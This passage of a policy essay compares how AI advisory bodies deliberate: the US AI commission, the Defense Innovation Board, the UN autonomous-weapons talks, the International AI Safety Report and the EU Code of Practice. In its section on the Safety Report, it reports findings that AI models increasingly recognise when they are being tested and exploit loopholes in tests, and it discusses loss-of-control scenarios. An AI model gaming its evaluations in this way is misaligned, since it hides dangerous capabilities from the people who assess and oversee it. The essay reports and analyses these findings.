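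The commissioners wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. They concede that nobody could verify such a promise, but argue that a country has less reason to build a risky automated launch system if it is confident that its rivals are not building one. They call this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating even when it trusts the other. They are describing an assurance game, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the others do. The mislabelling matters because an unverifiable promise can help in an assurance game but is almost useless in a prisoner's dilemma. They add in a footnote that the promise would not reassure leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order.

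The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping a human in the loop. By then the commissioners had also recommended, in another footnote, that AI should assist with early warning of a nuclear attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) reports a concern among its advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough, because AI can make the information people use to decide less reliable. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning would still make the decision, but would base it on false information. The commissioners expected AI to help eliminate false detections. It might, but tests are needed to determine whether it would do more good than harm.

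### The closed meetings and the lawsuit

EPIC asked the commission for records and sued in 2019 when it did not get them. According to Law & Crime, EPIC alleged that the commission worked "almost entirely in secret" and published no notices, agendas or minutes for most of its meetings.

In December 2019, Judge McFadden (2019) denied the government's motion to dismiss part of *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He held that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so people could request its existing documents. The ruling left open whether the commission also had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records without waiting for a request.

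In his second opinion, for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), McFadden ruled that one body could be subject to both laws and that the commission was. Lawfare explains that the commission therefore had to hold open meetings and release materials proactively. The parties settled in July 2021, and EPIC (2021) credits the case with forcing the commission to meet in public.

In their preface, the commissioners name transparency as one of their two guiding principles. They report five public plenary sessions, more than 2,500 pages of released records and 700 pages of drafts posted for comment, but they don't mention the lawsuit. Some secrecy was unavoidable because the commission received classified briefings, but much of its subject, such as research funding and visas for engineers, was not secret.

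This criticism of the commission has the best evidence, because a court agreed with it. But the remedy had limits. The five plenaries lasted about 15 hours in total, which would have given the commissioners little more than a minute per page of the final report even if they had discussed nothing else, so most of the argument must have happened elsewhere. The ruling also came seven months after the commissioners had defended autonomous weapons in their interim report.

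### One argument in sixteen chapters

The final report suggests that the commissioners did more than add up their views, which would probably have produced contradictory chapters or a list of requests with no order of priority. Although the eighty recommendations from six lines of effort look a little like such a list, the commissioners put leadership, talent, hardware and innovation first. They also connect the parts with one argument, which is that China is catching up, the US could lose its technical advantage within a decade, and the government therefore has to reorganise and spend more.

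A reader can reject the first step of that argument and see which recommendations depend on it. Suchman does roughly this when she disputes the commission's premises and asks whether preparing for conflict helps create the enmity it is meant to address. Her criticism implies that the members agreed too much. A commission can avoid the discursive dilemma by appointing people who already share the important premises, but its members then scrutinise those premises less.

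Admirers praised the same clarity. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, told Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021) that the AI commission's report was probably the most important by any commission since the 9/11 Commission's. Commissions like this tend to judge themselves by how much of their advice the government adopts. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests that they appoint members of Congress with influential committee posts and write specific legislation. The AI commission did draft laws and executive orders, and Congress adopted some of its recommendations before the final report appeared. Adoption shows that the advice was persuasive and usable, but not that its judgments about the safety of weapons were correct.

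The commission closed in 2021. That October, Schmidt founded a non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue similar work, with Bajraktari as its chief executive. The court's rulings on the commission don't apply to a private body, so EPIC could not use them to see the project's papers.

### How the Defense Innovation Board wrote its principles

The Defense Innovation Board worked on a narrower question and was more open about it. In July 2018 the Pentagon's leaders asked the board for ethics principles for military AI. The Department of Defense says that over the next 15 months the board interviewed more than 100 people, held public listening sessions and met monthly with an informal working group of officials. The board's *AI Principles supporting document* records two public listening sessions and three consultative ones.

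Anyone could send comments to the Defense Innovation Board, and its *Public Comments* includes letters from a professional society for ergonomics and an employee of the consultancy Accenture. The board also tested the principles in a classified setting, according to Asymmetric Dialogue's *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?* (2019), a blog post that appears to copy a press report. Such a test can expose a principle that sounds sensible but would be impossible to follow in combat. Outsiders have no access to the results, so they can't tell whether this one did.

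The board voted in public at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) records 12 voting members at a three-hour session, with Schmidt among them. They approved five principles and 12 recommendations, as GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* reports. The principles are that military AI should be:

- **Responsible:** humans exercise appropriate judgment and remain answerable for the results.
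- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** technical staff understand how a system works and can audit it.
- **Reliable:** each system has a defined use, and engineers test it for that use throughout its life.
- **Governable:** a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and someone or something can switch it off if it misbehaves.

The Pentagon adopted all five of the board's principles in February 2020, with changes. The board had written that the department "should" take steps to "avoid" unintended bias, and the department wrote that it "will" take steps to "minimize" it. Changing "should" to "will" made the principle firmer, but changing "avoid" to "minimize" weakened it, although nobody can honestly promise to avoid all bias. The department also removed the board's reference to systems that unintentionally escalate a conflict,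 and kept a general one to unintended behaviour.

American Security Today's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* quotes the US defence department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, who called the recommendations thorough and said they led the department to adopt the principles. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), from a think tank that works on defence, also welcomed the principles but warned that putting them into practice would be harder and would need support from senior officers and more technical expertise.

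EPIC's objection to the membership of Schmidt and the contractors applies to this board too. The charge of secrecy is weaker here, except for the classified exercise. The board's wording could also be criticised. "Appropriate levels of judgment" echoes the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons, so its officials could accept the principle without changing anything they did. A commander can't tell from the phrase how much judgment is enough. The Pentagon had asked the board for a statement of values, but the phrase is worded like a negotiated compromise.

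### Task forces and summer studies

The Pentagon has long had two other sources of technical advice, which organise their work in opposite ways. The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, answered questions through temporary task forces. A senior official set the terms of reference, and the board assembled a group, usually of its own members, retired officers, academics and people from defence companies. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) mentions reports on reforming weapons testing and bringing in more digital engineering. The board's 2016 study of autonomy urged the Pentagon to speed up its use of autonomous systems and prepare for enemies who had them.

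JASON is a group of a few dozen independent scientists, mostly from universities, that has advised the US government since 1960. Its members choose their own successors. They work together for several weeks each summer, do many of the calculations themselves and write the studies they sign. People who work through a problem together will notice if one chapter assumes something that another denies, which is harder for people who only comment on a draft. But a task force that includes a former programme manager may know much better which reforms the Pentagon could carry out.

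In a 2017 study of AI for the Pentagon, JASON's scientists doubted whether engineers could verify deep learning systems, which learn from data, with the methods they use for ordinary software. They thought this could be an obstacle to using such systems in lethal weapons. Four years later, the National Security Commission on AI judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable weapons. Both could be right if the procedures kept unverified systems out of service, but the Pentagon would then field fewer autonomous weapons than the commission seemed to want. A reader of both reports would also want to know which methods had improved in between.

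Critics of JASON have mostly complained about its membership and its secrecy. It picks its own members, which can make a group narrow, and many of its studies are classified. Its independence has also frustrated sponsors. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its support in 2002 after JASON refused to admit members the agency had chosen. In 2019 the Pentagon let its contract with JASON lapse, and the agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads took over as its sponsor.

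Neither format has a long enough published record of right and wrong conclusions to judge which gives better advice on AI. The argument for JASON's format is based on how its members work.

### Two boards become one

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, merged the Pentagon's two boards, according to the department's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The department blamed overlapping and indecisive groups for delays. The new board says it will combine the technical depth of one predecessor with the other's work on management and practice. It had 33 members after a second round of appointments, and the department said the board would replace "competing recommendations" with fast and coherent guidance.

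One board is likely to be faster than two, and officials sometimes use a second committee to put off a decision. But coherent guidance is useful only if reasoning made it coherent. The secretary learns that a weapon's safety is uncertain if two boards study it separately and disagree, but may see only the result if one board settles the disagreement internally. The announcements don't explain how the new board will deal with disagreement among its members.

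The public can also see less of the board's work. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced a closed meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, from 12 to 14 May, for ten hours each day. The law allows a board to close a meeting to protect classified information, so the closure is not necessarily improper. By contrast, the Defense Innovation Board debated its AI principles in front of an audience one morning in 2019.

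### A group of governments that all have to agree

Despite its name, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons is a negotiating body. Its members are governments, and it works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. Its texts are therefore compromises, and the fair question is what kind of compromise the consensus rule allows.

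In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Governments accepted that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that countries should review new weapons for legality. They also agreed not to describe the technology as if it were human. The principles do not ban any weapon, and the National Security Commission on AI, which opposed a ban, recommended building on them.

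In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group to formulate elements of an agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected these elements in a "rolling text", which he circulated to governments, revised after they commented, and circulated again. The text provisionally described the weapons as systems that can select and engage a target without a human stepping in. It proposed prohibiting those that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the others.

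A rolling text lets a chair try wording that no government has proposed, and lets governments respond without committing themselves. This helps when they disagree about how to express something they all want, but it helps less with a phrase such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some governments wanted "control" because it implies that a person can intervene, while the United States preferred "judgement". The chair could put both words in the draft, but he had no power to adopt it. In September 2025, 42 countries said the text was a good enough basis for negotiations, but their support was not enough under the consensus rule.

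At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russian objections to the procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings. After four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the delegates finally agreed to more talks.

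Governments gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and campaigners told CNA that the mandate was watered down. The word "elaborate" is consistent with both the praise and the criticism, because it commits governments to writing something but not to negotiating a treaty.

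These critics object partly to who sits in the group, since countries that build the weapons have seats, but mostly to the power that the rule gives each member. They are not complaining about secrecy or about a text that adds up opinions. A vote held a month earlier provides an unusually good comparison. In a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, 163 countries backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That was about five sixths of the UN's members, but the group, where any one of 128 countries could refuse, still did not produce a mandate to negotiate. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Assembly has more members than the treaty and its resolution bound nobody, so countries risked little by voting for it.

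Defenders of the consensus rule argue that a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the countries that make them. Supporters of a ban point to the 1997 landmine treaty, which like-minded governments negotiated outside the consensus system. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but most other countries did, and many destroyed their stockpiles.

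## What changes when a chair or independent drafters control the text?

The chair of the autonomous weapons talks could add text to a draft but could not adopt it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had the final say over the wording of its first edition. Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can be used for many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT). Their power fell between that of the two chairs, because they controlled the drafts but the Code would achieve little unless AI companies signed it.

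When a chair or independent drafters control the text, participants can't remove a sentence just by refusing to agree to it. They have to persuade whoever is drafting, and some get better opportunities to do so than others. Most of the evidence is official procedures, published drafts and complaints from participants, which show how the texts changed better than they show why.

### What Bengio could decide

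The procedures that the UK Government published in February 2024 covered two versions of the Report's first edition, an interim one that appeared in May 2024 and a full one that appeared in January 2025. The work had six steps:

1. The chair decides the scope, with advice from a panel of experts whom governments have nominated.
2. The chair appoints the writers and a separate group of senior advisers. The secretariat handles recruitment and can suggest names.
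3. The writers summarise the available research.
4. The panel, with a nominee from each country at the Bletchley summit and one from the UN, comments on drafts. It meets at least twice, and the chair leads the meetings.
5. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides.
6. The panel sees a near-final version, and members who still disagree can have their views noted.

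Step five is the main difference from the EU's expert group on ethics. Supporters of a disputed sentence had to convince only Bengio, whereas in the EU group they needed everyone else to tolerate it. A nominee who disliked a finding could have a note of disagreement included in the Report but could not have the finding removed. Bengio still had a reason to seek wording the panel could accept, because the Report would be of little use if governments ignored it. The procedures did not require him to disclose how often he overruled the panel.

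Accounts differ on who agreed to give him this power. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) says that the UK government set the procedures unilaterally, while the government's own *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that the chair and the panel agreed on them. Both could be true if officials wrote the rules and the panel accepted them afterwards.

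### The writers and the secretariat

Most of the people credited in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) did not write it. The interim version had over 70 contributors, but 32 were government nominees and 26 were senior advisers. The secretariat worked inside the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models.

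By the 2026 edition, the writing team had grown to more than 30 people, with a clearer hierarchy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, along with three chapter leads, four core writers and a wider writing group. Lead writers who see every chapter are well placed to notice when one contradicts another, while an ordinary committee may have nobody with the time to do this.

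The secretariat also changed. Nine of its 14 named staff came from the AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works, which made the Report less dependent on the British government and more on its chair.

On paper, Bengio's authority became less absolute. The 2024 procedures gave him alone the final decision on content. In the 2026 edition, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership, while he kept ultimate responsibility. That wording leaves unclear who would make the final decision if he and the writers disagreed.

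Reviewers still had no control over the text. Outside specialists read early drafts. The government nominees, the senior advisers, and industry and civil society representatives then read a consolidated draft, and the writers used their comments "where appropriate". The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK government claims that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content of the 2025 version, but it also says the writers considered industry's comments. More accurately, companies could influence the content but not control it.

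### Loss of control in three versions

The three versions' treatment of loss of control shows how this arrangement deals with a disputed subject. Loss of control is a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. All three versions of the Report discuss it in the main text, whereas the EU's expert group reduced its explanation of a similar danger to a footnote.

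The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious". It says that some researchers see little progress towards the kinds of system that could cause such failures, while some leading researchers emphasise hypothetical scenarios in which they happen. It adds that several hundred AI researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. This is mostly a collection of views, although the report warns that expert opinion cannot replace research. The discussion does not show which step in the scenario the experts disagree about.

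Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still described expert opinion as varying greatly, but its writers now set out two conditions for the risk to arise. First, future AI systems would need far greater capabilities than current ones, enough to undermine human control. Second, some systems would have to use those capabilities to undermine control, either because somebody designed them to or because of a technical fault.

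This resembles the shared model the members judging Heron needed. A sceptic can say which requirement they doubt, and the writers can report evidence on each. They found "modest advancement" on the first requirement since the interim version.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also find that models have become better at telling tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This finding is relevant to their judgment about loss of control because experts rely partly on tests to judge what current systems cannot do.

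The passage gets a mixed result on the three-question test. Its conclusions now follow better from its premises. In 2025 the writers argued that managing the risk might take substantial preparation, despite the uncertainty, which follows if the harm could be severe and the preparation slow. But the passage gives no scale for "modest", so a reader can't tell how much more progress it would take to change the assessment.

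On the second question, the stated reasons for the changes between versions are new research findings, as they should be. But the procedures did not require anyone to publish the panel's comments, so outsiders can't check whether a government's objection also changed the text. On the third question, the 2024 version mostly lists conflicting opinions side by side, while the 2025 version partly explains them.

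The chair's authority may not have caused the improvement, because the later writers also had more evidence and time. They still couldn't resolve every difficulty in the field. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither AI research nor experience in other dangerous industries provides enough support for a common definition that people could act on.

### What it costs to rely on one chair

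Readers who doubt Bengio's judgment have only limited protection against it. He signed the statement on extinction that the interim version cites, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. His writers still reported the sceptics' case. His senior advisers for the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned about losing control of AI. Another is Arvind Narayanan, one of the two experts the US advisory committee cited when it called the evidence for catastrophic risks largely speculative. But advisers have no vote, and another chair could choose a narrower group.

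Bengio also chaired one of the four working groups that drafted the EU Code. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of that group, advised him on the 2026 Report, and Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of another group, was one of the Report's writers. Because of this overlap, agreement between the Report and the Code is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people had written them.

The chair's choice of scope can slant a report even if every sentence is accurate. Pouget and colleagues note that the interim version covered only general-purpose AI, which left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms. It also focused on risks, although many governments care at least as much about benefits. Ireland's nominee objected that the tone was too negative.

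Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope further in 2026, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Bengio explains that they consulted widely first and wanted to complement the UN panel, which can cover the broader concerns. The narrower scope leaves more space for risks that few other bodies examine in depth. But a minister who reads only this Report gets no help in comparing biased software with AI-assisted bioweapons. Which deserves attention is partly a value judgment, and giving the chair authority over scope lets one scientist make it for about 30 governments.

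Governments may also feel less committed to a text that they didn't approve. Pouget and colleagues contrast the Report with those of the UN climate panel, which typically take five to seven years to produce but are easier for governments to build into their policies because governments approve the summaries. The researchers doubt that one body can provide both speed and political support. They recommended that the UN run a process with deep government involvement while independent scientists produced a separate annual assessment of advanced AI. The UN panel that governments later created does not submit its findings for their approval, so neither it nor the Report offers the kind of endorsement that Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN.

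Because the United States attended the Bletchley summit, it had a place on the Report's panel under the 2024 procedures, but it is not among the countries listed in the 2026 edition. The change of government in Washington may explain this better than the chair's powers do. Whatever the reason, the edition was published without a nominee from the country where most of the leading AI developers are based.

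The British government, not Bengio, banned policy recommendations from the Report. The ban may partly explain why governments accepted such a powerful chair, since they can more easily give a scientist the final say over a text that doesn't tell them what to do. It also means that the Report can describe a choice but not advise on it. The 2026 Report, for example, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless measures and governments that wait may leave people unprotected, but it can't say which mistake would be worse.

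### Thirteen drafters and a thousand commenters

The drafters of the EU Code did have to say what companies should do. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which could cause harm across the EU (the Act calls this "systemic risk"). The Code sets out how to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance another way. That may take more time and work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

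The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, first leaned towards drafting the Code in private. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that the office changed course after public and political pressure. It then appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, partly for their independence, including having no financial interest in the outcome.

The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave about a thousand people and organisations two weeks to comment. They received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and released the next draft on 19 December. That left them three weeks to read the submissions, at about 17 a day, and rewrite the text.

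In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs warn that an unchanged passage might only mean that they hadn't got to it yet. When a passage hadn't changed, commenters therefore could not tell whether the chairs had rejected their argument or run out of time. The chairs also admit that they had concentrated on improving individual commitments rather than on making the parts fit together. Independent drafters can write a coherent text more easily than a committee of a thousand, but they still need time to do it.

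### How discrimination left the main list

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs named six systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. The third draft listed four, and the final version of July 2025 kept the same four.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
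| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed under its original name | Listed |
| AI that automates AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Listed, along with disinformation | Narrowed to large-scale, harmful manipulation | Narrowed to harmful distortion of people's behaviour | Listed |
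| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed | Moved to a list for "potential consideration" | Not among the four |

The chairs explain several of these changes in notes inside the drafts, which the EU's earlier expert group did not do. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they say they restored the name "loss of control" because commenters found it clearer. They removed other risks from the main list because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. They call some of the removed risks serious but argue that other parts of the Act and other EU laws, such as the data protection rules, deal with them better.

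*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the campaign group CDT, calls this reading of the law too narrow. It points out that a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of these risks. The definition gives the chairs a good argument, because an old and simple model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as an advanced one. But simple models can also help people spread manipulative messages, and the chairs kept manipulation on the list. They narrowed it, partly to emphasise manipulation over a series of exchanges, which advanced models probably do better. Their reasoning is therefore defensible, but the Act supports both readings.

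The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl report in *Coded for Privileged Access* that Google and Microsoft had both lobbied governments, in identical wording, to make discrimination an optional risk. This is good evidence that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but it doesn't show that their lobbying persuaded the chairs, who might have reached the same conclusion from the Act's definition.

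The notes help answer the test's second question, whether a change came from evidence or merely from an objection, because they give reasons that readers can assess without knowing who raised them. For example, in the second draft the chairs dropped a rule requiring a company's safety report to match the documents it used internally to make decisions, after commenters warned that under it lawyers might insist on approving research into dangers before staff could begin. But the notes usually refer only to "stakeholders", so readers can't tell whether one company or a hundred charities asked for a change.

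Loss of control stayed on the list throughout, even though experts disagree about how likely it is. The Code requires developers to assess the risk but not to accept a particular estimate of it, so it doesn't depend on experts agreeing. Any committee can do the same if its members agree on what to test but not on what the tests will find.

### Who got to speak to the drafters

Companies that develop general-purpose models attended separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited, and that about 350 other organisations had no access. In ordinary working group meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* adds that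 ten preselected people could speak at each meeting.

The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the company workshops with everyone, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources say it did not. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. One participant says officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relies partly on anonymous interviews, but the Commission confirms that the separate workshops took place.

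Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. Both complaints could be accurate, because companies were a small minority of the participants but each had far more access to the chairs. Which imbalance mattered more depends on how the chairs worked. Google would have had reason to worry if the chairs had counted comments for and against each passage. But if they learned more from small-group conversations than from hundreds of written submissions, the workshops gave the companies a considerable advantage.

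There was a reasonable case for the workshops, because the chairs needed to know whether a company could carry out a test or a security measure, and often only its engineers could tell them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement to Corporate Europe Observatory as a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Publishing the minutes would have kept most of the benefit of the companies' expertise while letting others challenge what they said.

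In their opening statement to the third draft, the chairs openly list the workshops among the main features of the process, alongside the surveys, working groups and meetings with governments and the European Parliament. They describe the text as the work of hundreds of participants and themselves as independent.

Their notes show that they tightened some requirements and loosened others. They tripled how long companies must keep records of serious incidents, from 12 to 36 months, because commenters found 12 too short. But they gave companies until November 2025 to find outside assessors. They also weakened a requirement to publish safety documents, even though they noted that publishing them was already common in the industry.

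The consultancies hired to support the drafting were a less visible part of the process. According to Euronews (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that these firms had conflicts of interest. One of them, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt a Microsoft AI product. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources say the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments. If so, they could have affected what the chairs noticed, although nobody has shown that they distorted a summary.

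Industry groups complained about the process too. *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Disruptive Competition Project, criticises the rushed start and asks for better protection of trade secrets. The European Writers' Council, which wanted stronger copyright rules, also complained that the procedure was rushed.

### The companies still had to sign

The drafters controlled the wording but still had to bargain, because companies could refuse to sign. Meta said it would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission wanted to give the companies enough to get them to sign, but not everything they asked for.

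This pressure was probably greatest at the end, when the process was least visible to the public. The third draft appeared in March 2025 and the final Code in July, two months after its deadline. MediaLaws reports that drafting paused after criticism of the third draft and that consultations with developers followed. In June, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued for a stronger Code in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published by Tech Policy Press. They wrote that a few leading American companies had held bilateral meetings and had exclusive access to the latest text, but their article does not establish which passages changed as a result.

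Google and Microsoft signed the final version, but Meta refused. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code, and that the Code leaves developers considerable discretion over how to comply. Still, Meta's refusal did not amount to a veto, since the Code took effect anyway.

The International AI Safety Report did not have this problem, because nobody had to sign or obey it. Giving a chair final say over the text therefore protects an assessment better than it protects a set of rules that companies can decline. One remedy is for the drafters to publish their assessment of a risk before anyone negotiates what companies must do about it.

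### What experiments say about leaders

In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested in the laboratory whether a committee gains from having a leader. They had students at Berkeley run a simulated economy. In each game, the students set interest rates for 20 periods and tried to keep unemployment at 5 per cent and inflation at 2 per cent. They started each period with 100 points and lost 10 for every percentage point by which they missed either target. They lost another 10 points each time they changed the interest rate.

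At some point in the first half of the game, government spending rose or fell without warning. The students had to work out from noisy figures whether this had happened and then respond. They played alone and in groups of four or eight. Some groups had a leader, whom the researchers chose for doing well playing alone.

Groups did better than individuals and were no slower. But groups with leaders did no better than groups without them, even though their leaders had shown some skill at the task. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and the difference was often too small to rule out chance.

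This is evidence against assuming that a competent leader will improve any committee. It is weaker evidence about a chair like Bengio, because the students shared the same goal and saw the same figures, so their leaders had no opposed interests to overcome. The leaders also couldn't choose the members or overrule all of them, and nobody had to write a coherent text.

A chair with the last word can do better than a vote, but only by taking the panel members' judgments into account. Suppose a chair judges correctly whether Heron is safe 90 per cent of the time and each of three panel members does so 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and Heron is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a majority of the panel would be right about 90 per cent of the time, about the same as the chair alone.

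The chair does best by overruling the panel when it is split but giving way when all three members disagree with the chair. The chair would then be right about 94 per cent of the time. However, a chair who wrongly believed they were right 99 per cent of the time would overrule even a unanimous panel, and so gain nothing from the panel. A rule that made the chair publish a reason whenever the whole panel disagreed with them would target the cases where overconfidence does the most damage.

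How the chair runs the discussion also matters. The psychologists James Larson, Pennie Foster-Fishman and Timothy Franz studied this in *Leadership Style and the Discussion of Shared and Unshared Information in Decision-Making Groups* (1998). As in the hidden-profile experiments, each group had shared and unshared facts to discuss. Some groups had a participative leader, who encouraged others to contribute, and others had a directive leader, who steered the discussion more firmly.

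Groups with participative leaders discussed more information, both facts that everyone had known beforehand and facts that only one person had known. Directive leaders were more likely to repeat information that had come up, especially facts that only one person had known. Both habits are useful, because a fact affects the decision only if somebody mentions it and the group takes notice. The quality of the decisions depended on the combination of the leader's style and what the leader had known before the discussion, so a group with a directive leader risks a worse decision if that leader starts with poor information.

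In the earlier Heron example, each member had a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any finding they knew, and the group heard an average of 2.6 of the four reassuring findings but only 1.8 of the six worrying ones. If a participative chair drew members out until that chance rose to 60 per cent, the group would hear about 3.7 reassuring findings and 3.6 worrying ones. The discussion would no longer sound clearly reassuring, although it would still understate the danger.

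The Code's drafters received written submissions from hundreds of participants, so they had far more information than any laboratory group, but they could not give every submission the same attention. They were more likely to remember a company's position when they revised the text if the company had explained it in a workshop.

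## Does it matter who staffs the committee?

Most members of advisory committees have other jobs, so staff do much of the reading and writing. Because staff see all the evidence and every draft, they can improve a committee's reasoning, but they can also steer it. The best-documented example is the commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, although most of what we know about how it worked internally comes from the people who ran its staff, who had reputations to protect.

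### What staff do and how they can steer

Staff gather evidence, write first drafts, merge comments and keep the argument consistent. Suppose the committee assessing Heron has three staff. They get the test logs and interview the testers, which no member has time to do, and write a draft. One member comments that 9 break-ins out of 30 is alarming, and another that the test systems were easier to attack than real ones. A good editor would go back to the logs, find out how many of the 9 systems lacked defences that real systems have, and put that number in the draft, rather than just write that the results "raise concerns but have limitations". The staff would also notice if one chapter assumed that Heron's safeguards hold and another assumed that they don't.

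The same jobs let staff influence the result. They can put open weights last on the agenda, when members are tired and want to finish. They can interview the developer's engineers but not the outside testers, and members who read only the summary won't know what is missing. Staff may also go easy on the body that employs them, even if nobody asks them to. The US National Security Commission on AI ran that risk when it borrowed staff from the Pentagon. The International AI Safety Report runs it too, because its secretariat comes mostly from a British government institute.

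A committee can't avoid these problems by doing without staff. The drafting would then fall to whichever members had time for it, and a large company can give its representative more help than a small charity can.

### One staff for ten politicians

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in 2002, with five members from each party. Its chairman, the Republican Thomas Kean, said it was "set up to fail" because party leaders had picked the members and the report was due in a presidential election year. But all ten members signed the report in July 2004 without dissent.

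The historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow ran the 9/11 Commission's staff. In emails to a journalist, published as *Shenon-Zelikow Correspondence about the 9/11 Commission* (Zelikow, 2008), he says he asked for a single non-partisan staff before he took the job. Congressional committees usually have one staff for each party. Zelikow thought that if every commissioner had personal staff, the commission would have "ten executive directors, ten staffs, and ten agendas". He, Kean and the Democratic vice-chair, Lee Hamilton, had to agree on every appointment. Zelikow's deputy, Kojm, and a colleague, Klein, write in *Bipartisan Investigations* (2017) that the leadership hired for expertise and never considered party.

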